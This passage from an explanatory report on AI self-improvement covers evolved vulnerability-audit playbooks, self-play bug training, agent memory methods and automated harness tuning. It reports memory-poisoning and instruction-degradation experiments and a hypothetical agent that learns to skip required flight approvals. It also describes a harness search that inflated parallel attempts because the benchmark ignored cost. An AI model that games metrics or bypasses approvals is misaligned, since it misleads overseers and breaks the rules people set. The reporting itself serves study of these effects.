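The playbook starts out empty. In each round the agent audits up to ten new cases with known flaws, plus a few old ones so that it keeps earlier lessons. An evaluator, which is also a language model, compares the findings with advisories that the agent cannot see. A third agent, the reviser, then edits the playbook to address the failures. The old and new versions both audit the next batch, and the better one survives. The researchers ran this process on 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025, froze the playbook, and tested it on 371 advisories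 from the first four months of 2026:

| Agent | Target flaws found, of 371 | Found with a full demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, empty playbook | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, evolved playbook | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1, empty playbook | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1, evolved playbook | 42 | 31 |
| OpenAI's Codex Security | 34 | 13 |

The gain for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is too large to attribute to the choice of test cases. Even if the agent with the evolved playbook had missed all six of the earlier finds, a net gain of 17 would be about three standard errors from zero. Chance could easily have produced the six extra finds for GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, because results changed in both directions. In roughly 2 to 7 per cent of cases, an agent found the target with an empty playbook but not with an evolved one. The rise in full demonstrations, from 18 to 31, is more likely to be real.

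Wang, Ng and colleagues stress that the evolved GLM-5.1 agent outperformed Codex Security, a commercial product. But GLM-5.1 with an empty playbook already found slightly more targets than Codex Security, so little of that result can be attributed to the playbook. The two systems also used different models and harnesses.

GPT-5.4 seems to have learned mainly to judge its own findings. The researchers checked samples of its serious findings that did not match the target flaw. With an empty playbook, 5 of 17 were false alarms, compared with none of 25 with the evolved playbook. The GPT-5.4 playbook requires a working demonstration before the agent reports anything. The GLM-5.1 playbook repeatedly instructs the agent to keep searching after it has found something, and GLM-5.1's false-alarm rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

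These results warrant caution because the researchers evolved each playbook only once, so another run might have turned out differently, and because GPT-5.4 graded every agent, including itself. However, the agents may be more useful than their low scores suggest, because finding a real flaw other than the expected one counts as a miss. EvoHunt has also led to 28 confirmed disclosures in 18 open-source projects.

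The agent does benefit from its own work, since it conducts its next audit with a playbook that its earlier audits helped produce. But the reviser follows fixed instructions that people wrote, and a better audit playbook does not make it better at revising playbooks. EvoHunt is therefore a bounded self-improvement loop that uses published advisories as its external standard.

### Bugs as training tasks

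Developers can also use bugs to update a model's weights. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes successful behaviour more likely, needs many tasks whose answers a program can check. For software agents, these tasks usually come from bug reports and tests that people wrote. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method that needs neither. It uses only the source code of real programs and the software they need to run, set up in a sandbox.

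The agent plants a bug in a program and then practises repairing it. Because the program worked before, running it can show whether the repair has restored what the bug broke. Training adjusts the agent's weights based on the results. The process then repeats with increasingly complex bugs, so the tasks can get harder as the agent improves, unlike a fixed set of tasks.

An agent trained this way might learn to fix only the kinds of bugs it plants itself, so the researchers tested it on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of work on real software projects. It improved steadily during training and did better than agents trained on data from people, though the researchers call these results early. The planted bugs are ordinary software bugs, so the experiment does not show that the agent got better at finding vulnerabilities.

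Self-play comes closer to recursive self-improvement than EvoHunt does. As in AlphaGo Zero, the system being trained supplies its own practice, so a better agent can set harder tasks for the next round and contribute to its own improvement. The loop is still bounded, because the training method stays the same and repairs are tested by running the code. Harder bugs are also not always more useful for training, since a planted bug can be difficult in ways that real bugs seldom are.

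The flaws that Glasswing finds could in principle become training tasks too. Wang, Ng and colleagues designed EvoHunt to keep learning from new advisories, some of which now describe flaws that AI found. AI findings would then help train the next AI auditor. But an advisory normally appears only after people have confirmed the flaw and had time to fix it, so this loop could run no faster than they do. By 2 November, Glasswing's open-source findings had received 733 advisory identifiers, compared with 37,966 candidate flaws, and only some of the corresponding advisories were public. Agents can practise on planted bugs without this delay, because those bugs exist only in a sandbox and no maintainer has to fix them first.

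## Agent memory optimisation

The playbook in EvoHunt is a simple memory that carries lessons from one audit to the next. Agents can also store other kinds of information in memory, such as a user's preferences, the layout of a website or the full record of an earlier task.

### Why an agent forgets

A model with fixed weights computes each reply from those weights and the text it receives, called the context. During a task, the harness adds the agent's actions and their results to the context so the agent can refer back to them. When the task ends, the harness discards the context and keeps only what it has saved elsewhere.

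The harness could save everything and put it all back into the model's context next time, but the records are long. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports a median record length of 103,886 tokens (words or parts of words) in the benchmark LongMemEval-V2, so ten such records come to about a million tokens. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a model's attention also gets worse as its context grows. Further training could put the experience into the model's weights instead, but that is expensive and hard to undo.

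A memory therefore has to be selective. For example, after a mix-up over dates, an agent that books trips for a company's staff might condense the long record of the booking into a one-sentence memory entry, "The booking system reads 03/04 as 3 April." When a new request comes in, the harness retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the context. Usually a small model turns the request and every entry into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and the harness picks the few entries closest to the request. If the booking system changes, the agent should update the entry, or delete it if it no longer applies. The harness may also stop retrieving an entry that is still stored, because newer entries outrank it in every search.

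### Lessons from successes and failures

In Reflexion, a 2023 method, the model writes reflections on its failures and uses them in later attempts. Chen and colleagues discuss it alongside methods that refine a single answer. Later methods keep the lessons for other tasks.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) gives an agent an empty memory and a stream of tasks. Before each task, the system retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the task, a model judges from the record whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then adds several new entries to the memory, with strategies drawn from successes and warnings drawn from failures, but never revises or removes old ones. Only the contents of the memory change, while the model's weights, the retrieval method and the instructions for writing entries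 stay fixed.

The reported scores come from the benchmarks' own checks, not from the model that judges the runs. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 48.8 per cent of the tasks with this memory and 40.5 per cent without any. It also took 8.3 steps on average instead of 9.7. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent. This gain is less certain, because an unchanged agent's score on that benchmark can vary by about as much from run to run.

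Recording lessons from failures as well as successes raised the agent's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent. The judging model was right about only 72.7 per cent of the runs, but this mattered little, since the agent's scores were similar when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an agent's lessons in one itemised playbook. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent has marked it as helpful or harmful. One model call attempts a task, another extracts lessons from the record, and a third drafts short additions or corrections. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. All three calls used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the gain cannot come from a stronger model coaching a weaker one. The system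 updates the playbook but not the model's weights or this division of labour.

The researchers tested the method, called ACE, on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate applications such as email. The unaided agent averaged 42.4 on the test tasks. After practising on separate training tasks, with only the results of running its code as feedback, it averaged 57.2. When the correct answers were available during practice, it averaged 59.4. The playbook roughly doubled the text the agent had to read per task, but providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which offsets much of the extra cost.

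### One good lesson and one bad one

Suppose the travel agent stores two lessons. The one about dates is correct, but the other, "Flights under €300 need no approval", is wrong. The agent inferred it from a booking that went through only because a manager had already approved the trip.

Of the next 100 tasks, 20 include a date that could be read either way. The agent gets ten of these right without the correct lesson and all 20 with it. Another 25 tasks involve a cheap flight that does need approval. The agent asks for approval in 20 of them without the wrong lesson, but in only five with it. The correct lesson gains ten tasks and the wrong one loses 15, so the agent would do better with no memory, and better still if someone deleted only the wrong lesson.

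The bad lesson can also reinforce itself. An unapproved booking still ends on a confirmation page, so a model that judges the run from its record may count it as a success and store the same advice again. Checking the company's approval records would catch the error, but the agent may not have access to them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured the damage from bad lessons in an experiment on labelling items in financial reports. They instructed the model that extracts lessons to produce harmful ones at set intervals:

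| Harmful lessons | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7 |
| None | 78.3 |
| Every tenth step | 77.0 |
| Every fifth step | 76.1 |
| Every step | 66.7 |

A few bad lessons did little harm as long as most were good. But the good lessons in this experiment came from practice with correct answers, which the travel agent does not have.

### Training a model to manage its memory

In ReasoningBank and ACE, a model follows written instructions on what to store and has not been trained to judge which entries will be useful. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from such methods towards using reinforcement learning to train models to manage memory.

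*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) trained a model to maintain notes on long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model sees the related notes and chooses whether to add, update or delete a note, or do nothing. A second model, whose weights stay fixed during this training, then answers a question using the updated notes. The reward depends on whether its answer exactly matches the reference answer, so nobody has to label each choice as right or wrong. The training set had just 152 questions.

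In one example, a man called Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and later says he has adopted another named Scout. An untrained model took the second statement to contradict the first, so it deleted the entry about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained model updated the existing entry to include both dogs.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the full system with Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.0 on F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. Mem0, an earlier system with the same four operations but no such training, scored 30.4. Better memory management accounts for only part of the gain, because Yan and colleagues also trained the second model to pick out the relevant entries before answering. Reinforcement learning was not essential, since a version trained only to imitate examples from GPT-5 scored 42.8.

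*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) introduces AgeMem, which trains a single model to manage both its memory and its context. The model has tools to add, update, delete and retrieve memory entries, summarise parts of the context and filter out irrelevant text. In each training run, the model first sees facts in casual conversation and may store them. The harness then wipes the context and sends irrelevant messages. Finally, it sends a question that depends on the facts, which the model can now retrieve only if it stored them.

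The difficulty is that the reward arrives long after the decision to store a fact. The training system therefore makes several attempts at the same task and gives each attempt an advantage

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where r is the reward for that attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, both μ and σ are 0.5. The successful attempts then get an advantage of about +1 and the failures about −1. Every step in an attempt receives the same value, so training makes an early decision to store the right fact more likely. It gives the same credit to a useless note from a successful attempt, and only many further attempts can separate the two.

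The reward combines another model's score for the answer with scores for efficient use of the context and the quality of the stored entries. The tools and the training procedure stay fixed. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 28.1 across five benchmarks without memory, 33.4 with the tools but no training, and 42.0 after training. Mem0 averaged 37.1. Training used only question-answering tasks, but scores also rose on the other four benchmarks, which include simulated household chores and science tasks.

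After training, the model added 1.64 memory entries per question-answering task, up from 0.92, and its retrievals fell from 2.31 to 1.95 per task. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that better entries made repeated searches unnecessary.

### Searching for a memory design

People designed the entry format and the available operations in all these systems. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) automates this design work with a search program called ALMA. A memory design in ALMA is a Python program with one function for storing experience and one for retrieving it. GPT-5 looks at earlier designs and their results, plans a new design and writes the code. ALMA tests the design with a fixed agent, which collects experience on one set of tasks and then attempts another set with the resulting memory.

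ALMA keeps every design in an archive, including the poor ones. When it chooses which to build on, it favours those with high success rates and those it has seldom used before. The search ran for 11 rounds and produced 43 designs for each of four text-based benchmarks, which cover household tasks, adventure games, rule puzzles and dungeon exploration. The agent ran on GPT-5-nano during the search. Xiong and colleagues then tested the best design for each benchmark on new tasks, with both GPT-5-nano and the stronger GPT-5-mini:

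| Memory | Success with GPT-5-nano (%) | Success with GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 41.1 |
| Most similar past record | 8.6 | 48.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 7.5 | 40.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, one cumulative set of notes | 7.2 | 46.5 |
| G-Memory, a graph of linked insights | 7.7 | 46.0 |
| ALMA's designs | 12.3 | 53.9 |

ALMA's designs did best on average, but the comparison favours them somewhat because the search tailored a design to each benchmark. The simplest human design, which just retrieves the most similar past record, beat the other three with both models. ReasoningBank gave almost no benefit, which suggests that a memory method's gain in one setting is a poor guide to its gain in another. The finding does not refute ReasoningBank's results on websites, because this test used different tasks, a small model to write the entries and a memory that stopped growing before the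 final test.

The search builds on designs that are not yet good because they may lead to better ones. With GPT-5-mini, the normal search found a design that scored 87.1 per cent on the household tasks, while a version that always built on the best design so far found one that scored 77.1 per cent.

*MemEvolve* (2025) describes a search similar to ALMA's, but it starts from an existing memory system, AgentKB, instead of an empty template. One candidate sorted the skills in each record into nine levels of detail, and another added a model that filters out irrelevant information during retrieval. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to the procedure an agent uses to build its playbook. The method reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, although training accuracy is weak evidence of a gain on new tasks.

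These searches change the mechanism that turns experience into lessons, which is part of the improver. In ALMA, however, the same model, GPT-5, does all the designing, and it does not get better at it except by having more past designs to consult.

### Memory kept and memory reset

An agent's scores may rise over a series of tasks because it is learning, or simply because the later tasks are easier. To tell the two apart, researchers run the same tasks twice, once with the memory kept and once with it reset. The gain from memory at task t is

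$$\Delta P_t = P_t^{\text{kept}} - P_t^{\text{reset}}$$

where P is the agent's performance. The model, the harness and the tasks must be the same in both runs. For the travel agent, the average over the next 100 tasks is a loss of five percentage points.

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, built a benchmark around this comparison, with 204 episodes in 26 series. In most series, an early episode gives the agent a fact, a procedure or a correction. The harness then wipes the context, and later episodes require that information without repeating it. Control episodes add irrelevant or outdated information to rule out other explanations for a gain. Four models, each in a harness called Hermes, had these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three runs:

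| Model | Memory reset | Memory kept | Gain in recalling facts | Gain in reusing procedures | Gain in replacing old information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.12 |

The kept and reset scores also cover a fourth type of task, in which the agent must look up information already in its memory. Memory helped all four models, but much more with recalling a fact than with repeating a procedure. The size of the gains partly reflects the benchmark's design, since the later episodes leave out information the agent needs. Many everyday work tasks would not depend on anything the agent had stored.

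Xiong and colleagues report more mixed results. They compared four human-designed memory systems with an agent that has no memory, using four benchmarks and two models. The agent did worse with memory in nine of the 32 comparisons, though some of the differences are small enough to be noise. On the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, Qwen3 4B averaged 44.0 without memory and 43.3 with LangMem, a widely available memory system.

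A real gain may still come from something other than the memory process the designers intended, so Xue and colleagues also check the records for signs that the agent saved, retrieved and updated the right information. Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13 from memory, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this check and nanobot 0.57.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) compares an agent's runs on the same 85 command-line tasks with and without a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, that manages memory and sends the agent reminders. The agent is the same in both conditions, but a gain could come from the second model's advice rather than from its stored memory. A stricter reset condition would keep the second model and empty only its memory.

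Paired runs can also test single entries. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* tests each of 60 stored entries on tasks it should help with, on similar tasks where it should be irrelevant, and on random tasks. Such a test would score the travel agent's two lessons separately, whereas a single overall score combines them. *EvoMemBench* (2026) distinguishes memory within one long task from memory across tasks, and tests each method only where it applies.

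### Stale entries, lost detail and accumulated errors

Outdated entries are a problem because they look the same as current ones. In PAST-Bench, some series give the agent a fact or rule and later replace it. With memory kept, GLM-5.1 scored 0.90 on these tasks, while MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.62.

Xue and colleagues tried to fix this with Hermes+, which makes five changes to how the harness handles memory, including a check on what the agent retrieves and a step that closes each session. On the tasks with outdated information, the gain from memory was 0.24 with all five changes, 0.16 with only the closing step, and 0.06 with only the retrieval check. Across the whole benchmark, the gain rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Hermes+ therefore seems to work for outdated information, but there is no clear evidence that it helps in general.

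Memory can also lose detail when a model repeatedly rewrites all its notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed this with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no notes.

ACE avoids this by editing individual playbook items and leaving the rest alone. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, ACE improved the average score by 17.0 points with these edits, compared with 3.6 points when the model rewrote the whole playbook each time. This remedy has the strongest support because the two versions differed only in how they updated the playbook.

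Careful editing does not help if the lessons are false. An agent labelling financial reports cannot run its answer to see whether it works. ACE's accuracy on this task fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when it learned during the test without the correct answers, and rose to 76.7 per cent when it had them. Dynamic Cheatsheet also did worse than the unaided model when it had no correct answers to learn from.

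Mistakes can spread from one task to the next through an agent's memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines agents that receive records of past tasks as examples to follow. If an agent copies a flawed record, the record of its new task may contain the same flaw, and the next task can draw on both. As the memory grows, irrelevant and conflicting entries also make it harder to retrieve the right ones.

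Agents could delete bad entries, but they rarely do. Qwen2.5 7B almost never deleted anything on the question-answering tasks before AgeMem's training, and did so about once in 12 tasks afterwards. ACE can use its counts of harmful advice to filter out items if the agent recognises the harm. People can also read the entries and remove false ones. But deleting an entry does not remove other lessons the agent wrote while relying on it.

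## Workflow tuning

Memory changes what an agent knows at the start of a task, and the workflow determines what it does after that. The workflow consists of the instructions the model receives at each step, the order of the steps and the checks on the result. Developers can adjust these by hand or have a program try many versions and keep the ones that score best.

### One model in five harnesses

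Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, ran five existing harnesses on four benchmarks without modifying them. Each row of this table uses a single model, so only the harness differs. Scores are in per cent:

| Task | OpenCode | Goose | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 72.7 | 50.5 | 71.3 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
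| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 43.4 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 70.1 | 43.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 60.7 | 43.4 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 33.3 |
| GAIA (multi-step questions for a general assistant) | 46.9 | 20.7 | 50.8 | 17.2 | 20.2 |

The harness that did best on the first two tasks did worst on the last, so a developer can't assume that a harness that works well on one task will work well on another. Some of the differences in score may be due to speed, because a run that times out scores zero.

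Instructions alone can also make a large difference. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a program searched for instructions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The program mixed irrelevant trivia into otherwise correct instructions, and accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent.

A harness has too many possible versions to test them all. Ursekar and colleagues list eight adjustable parts, including the prompt (the instruction text for a model call), the limit on steps and the rules for retries. Five options for each part would give 5⁸ (390,625) versions, and testing each on 100 tasks would take about 39 million runs. A search method therefore has to select a few versions to test.

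### Rewriting prompts after a diagnosis

GEPA changes only the prompts, not the model's weights or the order of the model calls. One of its test systems answers questions that need facts from two documents. The system finds and summarises the first document, and the model then writes a search query for the second. The original prompt for this step was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

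In each round, GEPA picks a version of the prompts and runs the system on a few training tasks. It collects the scores along with written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A model uses the current prompt, the record of the runs and the feedback to work out what went wrong and rewrite one prompt. GEPA then runs the new version on the same tasks. If the score rises, GEPA adds the version to a pool and tests it on a separate validation set.

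In the two-document system, the one-line prompt grew into detailed advice, including an instruction to search for what the first document had left out instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

GEPA keeps versions that have the top score on at least one validation task, and discards any that another version matches or beats on every task. The more tasks a version leads on, the more often GEPA picks it to build on. If version A leads on six tasks and version B on two others, GEPA picks A three times as often, but it can still build on whatever B does well. A search that always builds on the version with the best average tends to get stuck refining one idea. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, that approach led to an average gain of 6.1 points, compared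 with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

The search stops when it has used a preset number of runs, and GEPA returns the version with the best average on the validation set. Agrawal and colleagues compared the results with those of two other methods. MIPROv2 is an earlier program that tunes instructions and worked examples together. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. These are average scores on the test questions of six benchmarks:

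| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 runs per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Most of GEPA's runs were used to choose between versions, so a smaller validation set might reduce the number further. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, with 38.0 per cent against 32.0, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

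### Searching over graphs of model calls

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) lets the search change the order of the steps as well. Its scores are out of date because the models are from 2024, but *HarnessFlow* (2026) applies the same kind of search to whole harnesses.

AFlow treats a workflow as a graph. Each node is a model call with its own prompt, and code connects the nodes, so a workflow can branch, repeat a step or make several calls in parallel. AFlow's search may change the prompts and the connecting code, but the model and its settings stay fixed. AFlow also has ready-made building blocks, such as one that collects several answers and combines them into one.

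The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possibilities and spends more time on promising branches. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and the first is a single model call with an empty prompt. In each round, AFlow chooses a workflow to modify from among the first one and the best found so far. It picks workflow i with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

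where n is the number of workflows to choose from, sᵢ is the score of workflow i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow the same chance, and the second favours high scores. With λ at 0.2, a fifth of the choices ignore the scores. The constant α, set at 0.4, controls how strongly the scores count in the rest.

AFlow then gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record of which earlier changes to the chosen workflow helped and which failed, and the model makes one more change. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation tasks and records whether it did better than the one it was based on. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the average score of the best workflows stops rising.

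Adding a review step to a workflow doesn't always help. On a set of school mathematics problems, AFlow added a step that rewrote answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. A hand-designed workflow in which the model reviews and revises its own answers also did worse than a single direct call, averaging 70.7 compared with 72.8 across six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini.

AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 on these benchmarks, which cover question answering, code and mathematics. The best hand-designed workflow, which takes a vote among five answers, averaged 76.0. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe this 4.3-point difference as a 5.7 per cent improvement, which is a relative figure. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search of up to 20 rounds.

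### An agent that writes agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) removed most of the remaining restrictions. In its method, usually called ADAS, a "meta agent" writes each new agent as a Python function. The function must take a task and return an answer, but it can combine prompts, tools and steps in any way. The models and a basic framework of under 100 lines stay fixed.

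The search keeps an archive that starts with known designs. GPT-4, acting as the meta agent, reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes the code, then revises it twice to make sure the design is new. The program tests the new agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, GPT-4 has up to five attempts to repair it. The agent and its score then go into the archive, even if the score is low, and the meta agent selects what to build on next. The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, 30 in the experiments below.

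The new agents ran on GPT-3.5, so these results are history too:

| Task | Best hand-designed agent | Best ADAS agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics (%) | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (%) | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (%) | 31.6 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large, but the gain in science is within the margin of error. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues ran ADAS on AFlow's benchmarks, its agents averaged 67.2, which is 5.6 points below a single direct call to the same model. Because a competitor ran the test, it may not show ADAS at its best. Still, being able to write any agent evidently doesn't guarantee finding a good one in 30 rounds.

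### Whole harnesses in 2026

Recent systems edit the entire harness. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains, from using ELITE to improve an agent that repairs software. The agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent with the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, unchanged. The result is an average of three runs on a fixed subset of 60 of the benchmark's tasks, but the gain is still more than three standard errors from zero.

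ELITE searches for improvements to an agent's code over ten rounds, without testing the candidates on tasks. In each round, the model reads the code, looks for weaknesses and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one separately, starting from the same version of the agent. Ordinary scripts check that each new version runs and contains only permitted changes. The model then compares the working versions and writes one successor that combines the compatible ideas. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a program's full output with another that told it whether the program had ended in an error. The successor replaces the current agent only if it passes a stricter set of scripted checks.

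ELITE's search did not use results from the 60 tasks, so they serve as held-out tasks for it. Two rival systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, used results on these tasks to guide their searches and scored slightly higher, at 86.7 and 88.3 per cent. But on two other coding benchmarks, they scored within 1.3 points of the original agent, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. ELITE's search cost about $8, compared with $45 and $30 for theirs.

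Without the scripted checks, the final agent scored 59.4 per cent, no better than the original. But a version could pass the checks and still perform badly. Of the first seven versions in one run, six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent when the researchers tested them afterwards, and the other scored 3.3 per cent.

A search can also go on too long. In *HarnessX* (2026), changes to the harness raised scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.5 to 63.6 per cent by the third round, then fell to 50.9 by the fifth. A developer who deploys the latest version of a harness instead of the best one could lose most of the gain.

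### What extra model calls buy

A tuned workflow may do better partly because it spends more. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and each attempt has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, independently of the others. If the harness makes five attempts and takes the majority answer, the probability of a correct result is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

or 68.3 per cent. Now suppose a search finds a workflow that also takes a vote among five attempts, but has better instructions that raise p to 0.64. It gets 74.9 per cent right. Compared with the original single call, this looks like a gain of 14.9 points from workflow tuning. Matching the budgets gives a different picture:

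| | One call | Five calls and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 60.0% | 68.3% |
| New instructions | 64.0% | 74.9% |

The extra calls account for 8.3 points, which the developer could have gained without any search. The new instructions add the other 6.6. For a user who can make only one call per question, the instructions add 4.0 points.

A model often repeats the same mistake, so its attempts are not independent and voting usually helps less than this. In AFlow's tests, asking GPT-4o mini to reason before answering raised the average from 72.8 to 74.7, and voting among five such answers raised it to 76.0. AFlow's workflows added another 4.3 points, but the comparison did not match the number of calls, so some of that gain may come from extra calls. Calls also vary in length, so matching tokens or money is better than matching the number of calls.

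Automated searches tend to discover that a system can make more attempts at each task. In one run that Ursekar and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 was improving a harness for questions about business documents. Its last three edits raised the number of parallel attempts at each question from three to four, then five, then six. The benchmark scores only accuracy, so it did not penalize the extra attempts.

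A search that also counts cost can find savings, and if a cheaper harness scores higher, the gain can't come from extra spending. *HarnessPro* (2026) searches for harnesses with high success and low cost. One of its harnesses sorts tasks by expected difficulty. After 14 tool calls on a standard command-line task, it reminds the agent to avoid redundant checks, and after 44 it blocks further calls. The harnesses in *HarnessFlow* cost an average of $0.232 per task, compared with $0.398 to $0.561 for hand-built ones.

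The search also costs money. If a tuned workflow correctly answers 4.3 more questions in every hundred, a $44 search costs about a dollar per extra correct answer over 1,000 questions and about a cent over 100,000. A fair test should also give the alternatives the same search budget, for instance by letting a program make random edits and test them the same number of times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made this kind of comparison between five rounds of harness changes and five attempts at each task.

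### How well models design harnesses

*HarnessOpt-Bench* gives every model the same evaluation budget. Each model may test its harnesses on up to four times the number of cases in each of two task sets, and never sees the final test. Ursekar and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves,

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{1 - s_{\text{old}}}$$

where s is the score as a fraction. Converting the best result on each task back into percentages allows a comparison with the existing harnesses:

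| Task | Starting harness | Best tuned harness, average of three runs | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1 | 78 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.2 | 76 | 70.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1 | 45 | 60.7 |
| GAIA | 0 | 45 | 50.8 |

The models greatly improved every starting harness, but these were deliberately basic, and the one for GAIA didn't work at all. On two of the four tasks, even the best of 15 combinations of model and coding tool did worse than a harness that developers could already download. The models improved a stronger starting harness only a little. On Terminal-Bench, the average g was 0.31 from a non-working harness, 0.13 from a simple one and 0.02 from one that already scored 38.0 per cent.

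The budget covers only the tests, and the models' thinking time was unlimited. Repeated runs of the same model showed no sign that more thinking led to larger gains, though it may still explain some of the differences between models.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 12 or 24 hours to build an agent for mathematics, science, programming or command-line tasks. It also limited computing resources and what the finished agent could spend. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and task beat the human-built baseline on average, one of them by 0.2 points. Results also varied widely. The three agents GPT-5.4 built for software repair scored 16.8, 50.0 and 6.8 per cent. The best agents for reasoning tasks were simple and mostly relied on a majority vote over parallel attempts.

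These models are no longer the newest, and the skill is improving. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases from both Anthropic and OpenAI, covering November 2025 to July 2026, and in every series the last release produced larger gains than the first.

### Drawing out ability or creating it

None of these searches changes the model's weights, so they may only draw out abilities the model already had. This matters for Good's argument because the gains from tuning a given model would then end once its harness made full use of those abilities, and further progress would have to come from a better model.

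Several results support this view. Hu and colleagues suggest that ADAS gained little in science because GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge, whereas many of its errors in reading and mathematics were slips that a better workflow could catch. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tuning produced small gains when the starting harness was strong. In a comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the tuned agent solved fewer tasks in one try than the unaltered agent solved within five, so tuning could have produced its small gain just by making occasional successes more reliable.

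An agent's abilities also depend on its tools and the information it receives, and a search can add both. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the agent that could add tools and notes to its harness did far better than the one that could only revise its attempts. Agrawal and colleagues describe how information helped GPT-4o write code for an unfamiliar AMD chip. Its programs used 4.25 per cent of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and 16.33 per cent when it could consult technical manuals. GEPA could draw on such manuals in its feedback during its search, and a single prompt from that search raised the figure to 26.85 per cent without giving GPT-4o access to the manuals. GEPA had tuned the prompt on the same programming tasks, so the result may not carry over to new ones, but the prompt probably supplied knowledge that GPT-4o lacked.

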